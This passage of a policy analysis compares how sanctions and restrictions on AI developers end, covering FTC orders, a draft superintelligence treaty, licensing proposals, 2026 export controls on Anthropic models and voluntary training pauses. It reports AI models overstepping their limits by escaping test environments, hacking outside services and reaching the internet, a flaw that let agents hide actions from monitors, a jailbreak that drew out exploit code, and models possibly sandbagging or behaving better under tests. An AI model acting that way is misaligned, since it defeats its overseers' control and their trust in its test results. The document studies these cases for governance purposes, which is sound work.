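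If a court agreed with the Midas Project on three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million and could correct the failure and end the matter by publishing the missing assessments. SB 53 would not let the state hold back the next model until somebody had checked those assessments. These consequences are probably enough for missing paperwork, but they would be a weak response to a company that had hidden a dangerous result, since nobody would be watching it more closely afterwards.

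### Twenty-year orders from the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, has more experience than anyone with lasting orders against companies that misuse AI. It usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, so it issues an order, often by agreement with the company, that restricts future conduct and requires regular reports.

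FTC orders normally last 20 years. If the government sues a company for breaking its order, the 20 years start again from the date of the lawsuit. Until 1995 most FTC orders had no end date. The agency changed its policy that year, reasoning that nobody should presume the facts behind an order last longer than two decades. It is one of the few regulators that have generally used permanent measures and then dropped them.

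A company can ask for the order to end early if it shows that the law or the facts have changed. Correcting the original fault does not normally count, because the company is expected to do that at once, and the order lasts 20 years to make sure the fault stays corrected.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) restricted Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, for a fixed term rather than until it corrected a specific failure. Between 2012 and 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot suspected shoplifters. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or accused innocent customers. In December 2023, the agency banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, although the company said it had stopped more than three years earlier.

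The ban therefore began long after the harmful conduct had ended, so it could not have been meant to induce correction and makes more sense as protection. After the ban expired, the order would have required Rite Aid to test any similar system for errors and to shut it down if it could not control the risks. Following a ban with supervised use is sensible, although the order did not tie the ban's five-year length to any evidence about the company. Nobody will learn how well this approach works in Rite Aid's case, because the company closed its last shops in October 2025.

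The FTC also orders companies to delete models. In 2021 it acted against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used some of the photos to train facial recognition and had kept the photos of customers who closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and every model it had developed with them. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete models built with data collected from children without parental consent.

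Deletion happens once, so it needs no rule for when it ends. It takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, which makes it closer to correction than to a special measure. But a company that deletes a model still knows how to build one. By the time the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete its old model, the company had renamed itself Paravision and released a newer facial recognition model, which it said did not use the customers' photos.

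The FTC's order against Rytr, an AI writing service, lasted about a year instead of 20. One of Rytr's tools wrote product reviews from very little input, and the agency argued that customers could use it to flood websites with fakes. The final order, issued in December 2024, barred Rytr from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews. The two commissioners in office when the FTC set the order aside held that the original complaint had not shown a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

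Rytr had done nothing to earn its release. The agency's new leaders disagreed with their predecessors about whether the company had broken the law. That is a reasonable ground for ending a sanction if the original finding was wrong, but it also means that a 20-year American order can end early if the agency's majority changes. Rytr's release depended on who ran the enforcement body, unlike the releases of Iraq and Syria, which depended heavily on who governed those countries.

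### A draft treaty with no way back

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has the fullest set of sanctions of any AI treaty proposal discussed here. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote it. An executive council, initially the United States and China, would decide whether a state has violated the agreement. Article XI lets the council respond by ordering extra monitoring or restrictions, requiring the state to give up AI hardware, calling for sanctions, or recommending that other states take "protective actions", up to military strikes on data centres.

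Article XI gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, but sets no deadline or condition for ending the measures that follow.

The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, which accompanies a 2025 book on superintelligence, carries a version of the AI treaty. Its notes trace the dispute procedure partly to Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty adopts that article's power to recommend sanctions, but not its rule that a suspension of rights ends once the violator acts to comply.

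In practice, the council's voting rule would determine how long the measures last, because all of its "proactive" decisions need consensus. If lifting a measure counts as proactive, either the United States or China could keep extra inspections going in a third country by withholding its agreement, as the United States could with the ban on Iraqi oil. The rule also protects the two powers themselves, because a finding against China would presumably need China's vote. The council could stop either power from prolonging a measure this way by writing an end date into each order, and nothing in the draft prevents this.

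Two other provisions would make it harder for a violator to regain trust. Article II requires everyone to assume that unauthorised training above the limits aims at superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The draft does not set out what evidence would rebut this, so a state whose company had miscounted its FLOP would face that assumption without knowing how to disprove it. Article IV requires a state that discovers a run above the limits to report and stop it, and the run can resume only if the treaty's technical body approves.

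#### Strikes have an ending rule and inspections do not

Article XII is much more careful about protective actions. A state that attacks another's data centres must publish the conditions under which it will stop, and has to stop without delay if any of three things happens:

- the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ceased
- the target verifiably surrenders or destroys the hardware
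- the attacking state itself decides that the threat has gone

The draft thus has a clearer rule for ending an air strike than for ending extra inspections. It made sense to start with strikes because they could begin a war, but the same three conditions would work for lesser measures with little rewriting. A state that expected years of unlimited inspection after a small violation would have less reason to admit to one.

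Surrendering hardware is probably the most durable measure on the list. The paper estimates that a country without AI chips or the means to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas one that keeps its chips could move quickly. But a violator that gave up its chips could start buying them again unless the council had forbidden it, because chip sales between members carry a presumption of approval. The council must approve each transfer of chipmaking machines after assessing the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave the treaty. A past violation would presumably count against a buyer in that assessment indefinitely.

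#### Leaving costs more than cheating

The treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets members leave with 12 months' notice. Under Article XV, a state must first hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. After leaving, it can still face protective actions if credible evidence suggests that it is working on superintelligence.

A member that had obeyed every rule would therefore lose its hardware on leaving, while a violator that stayed might keep its own under closer watch. The reason for this apparent unfairness is that inspectors can keep checking the violator but would have no access to the state that left. Goldschmidt's proposal for nuclear safeguards that continue after withdrawal is based on the same concern. The AI draft goes further by requiring both inspection and removal of the equipment. A similar nuclear rule would have left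 North Korea with much less equipment for its weapons program.

The paper describes a stronger version, in which chip makers could build in locks that stop a chip from working unless several governments keep renewing its licence. Restrictions would then return as soon as one government declined to renew, instead of after the 30 days that snapback took with Iran. The paper estimates that secure mechanisms of this general kind will take another two to five years to develop, and the draft does not require the multi-government locks. The locks would also let any licensing government block the lifting of restrictions on a state it disliked.

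The paper proposes lifting the treaty's general limits when, for instance, researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Good behaviour by any one state would not satisfy this condition, so a violator that regained its ordinary status would still face the ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, like every other state.

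### Pauses during an investigation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests escalating responses for when inspectors suspect a violation but can't prove it. Inspectors would first ask for clarification. They could then investigate the suspicious site more closely and, if necessary, use methods that would normally be too intrusive, such as reading the developer's code. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computers while they investigate.

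A pause of this kind ends when the investigation does, but the investigation has no deadline. Baker and colleagues elsewhere price an advanced chip at $2 an hour. At that rate, pausing 100,000 chips would cost about $144 million every 30 days, even for a state that had done nothing wrong. The pause also covers only the computers that the inspectors know about, and a state that was cheating might be using others.

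Under the proposal, a closer investigation that finds nothing counts as evidence in the state's favour and at least partly resolves the ambiguity. This is a sensible answer to the worry that suspicion never ends. The IAEA closed its Libyan case on similar terms.

The last rung is a partial penalty, or one applied with some probability, for violations that inspectors cannot quite prove. It is meant for states that break the rules in many small, deniable steps. Suppose inspectors find four suspicious incidents, each with an independent 40% chance of being a real violation. A body that acts only when a violation is more likely than not would ignore all four, although there is an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) that at least one is real. If a partial penalty lasts, it is unclear what the state must do to end it, since an innocent state has nothing to correct. A small one-off penalty would avoid this problem.

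### Losing a licence

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes national regulators with a licensing system. Its paper *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would require developers to get a licence to train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and to present a plan for reducing the risks and shutting the system down. Large data centres would need their own licences, as would companies that build applications on a licensed model.

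The regulator would also ban some kinds of AI, such as systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems. If a developer broke one of these bans, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue it criminally. The proposal contains no rule on whether or when the developer could apply for a new licence.

ControlAI's proposal does not specify when a developer that loses its licence may reapply. Losing the licence would be close to lapse on correction if the developer could reapply the next day with a better plan, but a permanent ban if it could never reapply. Under American aviation law, a pilot whose certificate the FAA has revoked generally has to wait a year before applying again. ControlAI's proposal could include a similar rule without becoming weaker, and a regulator could set a longer wait for deliberate violations.

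### The missing case for permanent restrictions

None of these proposals argues for either keeping an AI developer or state under special measures permanently after a violation or restoring its ordinary status. The only permanent bans they contain either apply to everyone, such as the prohibition on superintelligence, or result from leaving a treaty.

Part of the reason is that researchers have concentrated on how to catch violators. For example, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a long study of inspection methods, leaves enforcement out of its scope. Studying detection first is reasonable, since a sanction is useless if nobody can detect the violation. But inspection is hard to separate from ending sanctions, because the evidence needed to end one also has to come from inspectors. Researchers designing a way to count the chips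 in a data centre could also consider what the count would show about a company that had previously hidden some.

The draft treaty could be used to argue for permanent restrictions. Its drafters believe that a single superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and that nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce one. If they are right, even a small chance that a former violator tries again might justify monitoring it permanently. But this reasoning supports permanent monitoring better than permanent loss of chips. The draft already allows any member to run existing AI systems under continuous inspection, on the theory that inspectors can distinguish this from training a new one. If they can, a former violator could do the same under closer inspection; otherwise, the problem extends to every member that runs AI systems.

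### The training run under each text

The table applies each text to the invented case, in which a company under-reports a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and corrects everything by month 6, but an older hidden run is discovered in month 20. It assumes that the false report violates SB 53. It also assumes that the report misled customers, because the FTC would have no case otherwise.

| Text | Month 0 | Month 6, after correction | Month 20, when the older run surfaces |
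|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fine; the Commission may restrict or recall the model | The company has deleted the model, so nothing remains to restrict | The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company gave it incomplete information |
| SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing to lift | Another fine, if the company also lied about that run |
| FTC order | Deletion, regular reports and perhaps a ban | The order continues, normally for 20 years | Penalties if the company broke the order, and a new 20 years if the government sues |
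| Draft treaty | The company's state must halt the run; the council may add monitoring, restrictions or loss of hardware | Any measures continue until the council lifts them | Any measures may still be in place, and the council can add more |
| Licensing proposal from ControlAI | Loss of licences and deletion, if the model had a prohibited capability | No rule on a new licence | The same powers again |

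EU and California law both come close to letting sanctions lapse on correction, but for different reasons. California's law imposes no restriction that would need lifting, while the EU's Article 93 applies mainly to a particular model, so deleting that model leaves nothing to restrict. Neither text clearly allows a cap on the company's later training runs, which was the heaviest burden in the hypothetical case. The Commission might try to justify a cap as a measure to reduce systemic risk, but the company would surely contest it.

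The draft treaty is the harshest of the five and the least predictable. The illegal run is 30 times the treaty's limit. Because the treaty binds states, the council's measures would fall on the company's whole country, including competitors that had done nothing wrong. The measures could end in month 7 or year 7, depending on relations between Washington and Beijing. The company's own government would decide separately how to punish it.

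If a regulator did impose the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the company could train more capable models under it over time. The draft treaty's paper cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after three years the capped company could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in month 0, which is nearly enough to rebuild the illegal model. Its competitors, limited to 10²⁵ FLOP, could still use ten times as much computing.

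A permanent cap set as a fixed number of FLOP would therefore stop protecting people from that model after about three years, but would still hold the company back against its rivals. The treaty addresses this problem for its own limits by allowing the head of its technical body to lower them immediately for 30 days, or for longer if the council approves. To keep its cap protective, a regulator would also have to lower it every year, and each time it would need a new reason to think that this company was the danger rather than its better-equipped competitors.

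## How restrictions on AI developers have ended in practice

In June 2026, the United States government restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, then withdrew the restriction 18 days later. The Commerce Department issued the order as a security measure under export-control law and never found that Anthropic had broken a rule, so the case is an imperfect example of a sanction for a violation. But the order placed a heavy continuing burden on Anthropic, and officials had to decide when the company had done enough, as a regulator does when ending a sanction.

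### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to the company quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

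Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

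In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the restriction on Anthropic the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice". According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it included instructions for applying for a licence but did not include the reason the restriction was necessary.

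Four members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what criteria he would use to rescind the order, who would decide, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). The administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

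Fortune (2026), citing people familiar with the talks, reported that officials privately told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed the government's security concerns. This is close to a sanction that lapses once the failure is corrected, except that nobody had written down what Anthropic had to correct.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies, agencies and other institutions to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

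Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, returned first, although Amazon's report was about the other one. The danger also depends on who can use a model, and the government had approved each of the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back. Mythos 5 remained informally restricted even after the formal controls ended. Anthropic restored it only to approved American organisations, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and was still coordinating with the government before offering it to others.

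### What Anthropic fixed and what it promised

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

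A 99% block rate is less reassuring if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. Repeated uses of one technique are not really independent, however, and Anthropic reports that when an attempt is not blocked, the model may give information too vague to help the attacker. An official deciding whether the company has corrected the flaw would need to check that claim as carefully as the block rate.

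Anthropic also accepted duties that continued after the order ended. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the company would look for security risks in the models and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately promised, with no end date, to give government testers early access to its most advanced models, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

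The Commerce Department could still reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change", according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. A new jailbreak, a new model or a new quarrel with the administration could count as changed circumstances. The European Commission's grounds for reopening a case are also broad, but they are defined as events that a company can recognise.

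### Whether the flaw justified the order

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It believed that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

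The company's later tests supported this objection. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If those results are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. In that case, the government could have ended the order after repeating the comparison, without waiting for a new classifier.

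But Anthropic had a large interest in that conclusion, and the government may have been worried about something else. Semafor reported American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A better filter on Fable 5 would not address that concern. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means a model reaching people who should not have it, such as a foreign military.

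Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic corrected the failure that led to the order or only the one it had guessed at. This is a serious weakness in a restriction that is supposed to end once the failure is corrected. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and harmful to global AI governance. A Commerce spokesman presented the speed of the reversal as an achievement, and it was probably the best part of the episode, because a measure that cuts off so many people should end soon after the reason for it is gone. The government's larger mistake was to impose the order without giving a reason that anyone could later check.

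A standard way to measure jailbreaks would help. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun drafting a scale based on four questions:

- How much does the jailbreak add to what existing tools can do?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

A government could use such a scale to restrict models that score above a certain level, then lift the restriction once a fix brings the score back below it. Since the companies that might face restrictions are drafting the scale, government testers should do the scoring.

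A dispute with the Pentagon ended differently. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Secretary labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked the resulting restrictions, and the government appealed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Anthropic got this relief without having to correct anything, because the court objected to the restrictions themselves.

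### Pauses that companies imposed on themselves

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, as defined in its safety framework, in an upcoming model called Astra.

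OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, gave both events as reasons for new precautions. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold while the company used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

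After a research model used a configuration error in September to get limited internet access, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Before restarting, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed what they found, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

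Anthropic also halted some evaluations and training environments in 2026 after its own agents reached outside systems. In November, it announced a delay that no incident had prompted. Chief executive Dario Amodei postponed the next flagship model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, and would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued.

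| Restriction | Condition for ending it | Who judged the condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None in the letter; officials wanted their security concerns addressed | Commerce Department | Withdrawn on 30 June |
| OpenAI's first pause | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI | Largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI's second pause | Repairs after agents tested the defences, with better monitoring and shutdown | OpenAI | Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
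| Anthropic's delay | Enough progress on safeguards | Anthropic | Due to last until January at least |

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. Outsiders got a partial look at OpenAI. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

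A company that pauses voluntarily deserves some credit, since it loses time and admits to a problem. But every extra day of the pause hurts the company, so it has a reason to judge its own repairs adequate. The FAA checks an airline's correction partly because the airline has the same incentive. If outside evaluators had to confirm the fixes before OpenAI restarted, the public would not have to rely on OpenAI's judgement alone.

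### What the second pause says about the first correction

OpenAI's second pause began about three weeks after it restarted its largest run. The company had strengthened its research environments and tested them with attacks in August, but a model got out in September, and the agents then found more ways to escape. Some of those weaknesses had probably existed in August. OpenAI's first correction was therefore incomplete, at least for keeping models off the internet.

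It may still have done some good. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model caught the September escape, in which an OpenAI model contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up web addresses. In July, OpenAI's models had hacked five outside services. A company that monitors its models closely will also discover more escapes than one that does not, just as heavily inspected factories have more recorded violations, so the short gap between the pauses is poor evidence that OpenAI was less careful than its competitors.

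A longer first pause might not have prevented the recurrence, because another month with the same tests might have missed the same configuration error. Before the second restart, OpenAI searched more broadly, looking for other ways out as well as fixing the one error. This was a step from lifting a restriction once the specific failure is corrected towards lifting it only after a wider check, and the whole pause took 11 days. A wider check can take years in a country with a secret nuclear programme, but it may be much faster in computer systems that the developer controls and wants to repair.

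### Three levels of correction

An AI developer can respond to a failure in at least three ways:

- Patch one model, for instance by adding a filter that blocks a known jailbreak.
- Change how it trains models, so that later ones are less inclined to break restrictions.
- Change the company's controls, such as its monitoring, its network security and its rules on who may start a training run.

The new Fable 5 classifier was a patch. OpenAI went somewhat further after an internal model that could work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. It can use the new tests on later models even if the changes to this model don't help with those.

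In November, The Insider described a change to OpenAI's controls called the Control Room. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a written argument that the task is safe to run. The system can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. That rule already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other work.

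A regulator should choose the level according to what caused the failure. When users trick one product into answering a forbidden question, a patch may be enough. If an agent escapes because the network was badly configured, patching that agent still leaves the next one able to escape the same way. And if managers falsified a report, as in the invented case, neither a filter nor better training would fix the problem.

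### Whether a fix lasts until the next model

One argument for keeping restrictions after a correction is that the fix may not work on the next model. A stronger model could give a dangerous answer to a request that a weaker model answers harmlessly, so a filter set for the weaker model may let too much through. Controls such as network barriers carry over, but a more capable model may find holes that earlier ones missed.

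More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely overall to violate safety and security restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the comparison does not show which of OpenAI's changes helped. A fix may still fail on a later model, which is a good reason to test it again before each release but a weaker reason to keep restricting a model on which it works.

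A model might behave better during such tests than in ordinary use, and OpenAI accepts that test conditions will never perfectly match real ones. If a model recognised that it was being tested, a regulator would learn as little from its clean results as from the good conduct of a firm that behaves well only during probation.

The problem is smaller for tests of what a model can do when it tries. Before the October restart, OpenAI told agents to escape and watched whether they could, so the test did not depend on the agents revealing their ordinary inclinations. Agents that deliberately held back could still spoil such a test. Restoring access in stages also helps, as it does at the end of a probation, because monitors see the model in real use while it still has few users.

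### When the restricted model goes out of date

A restriction on a named model can lose its purpose within months. In June, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. By early December, it had agreed to offer its GPT-6 family, including Astra and Sol 6.2, through SpaceX's coding tool, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). For most of its term, a two-year restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have applied to a model OpenAI had already moved on from.

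The company could also avoid the burden by releasing a similar model under another name. It would be better to cover any later model with the capability that caused concern, until the company shows that the correction works on that model. Restricting everything the company develops could punish it for years over a flaw in a single product. Anthropic's June commitments partly followed the narrower approach, since they covered protocols for future models without restricting those models in advance.

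### Whether a cap helps a less careful rival

A permanent cap on one developer could make everyone less safe if it allows a competitor that takes fewer precautions to take the lead. Anthropic used similar reasoning about voluntary pauses. It had committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities surpassed the company's ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company rolled back that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic worried that if one developer paused alone, others without strong protections would move ahead.

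For a sanctioned company, the argument depends on who would take its place. Suppose the leading developer has a 3% chance each year of causing a serious accident. A careful rival in the same position would have a 2% chance, and a careless one a 5% chance. If the cap makes the careless rival the leader with probability *p*, the new risk is:

5% × *p* + 2% × (1 − *p*)

This is below 3% only if *p* is less than one third, so the cap would reduce the risk of an accident only if the careful rival was more than twice as likely as the careless one to take over.

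A regulator would struggle to estimate *p*, or even to tell which rival is careful, because a company that monitors itself well may record more violations. Agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems in 2026, so neither company was an obviously safe replacement for the other.

The argument would also shield every leading developer from restrictions if regulators accepted it without evidence, because each could claim that its rivals are worse. Stricter rules for everyone would address the risk from careless rivals better than leniency towards a violator. If ordinary standards brought the careless rival's risk down to 3%, capping the leader could no longer raise the overall risk, whoever took over. Amodei has called for federal law for a related reason. He thinks voluntary measures will not bind every company.

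The competition argument applies much less to short restrictions than to permanent ones. Anthropic lost its two best models for less than three weeks in June, and during that time the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model to approved customers. In November, Anthropic chose to delay its next model by at least six weeks, which suggests that a leading company can bear such a delay. Extra inspections do little to reduce a company's lead however long they last, so competition is mainly an argument against long caps and bans.
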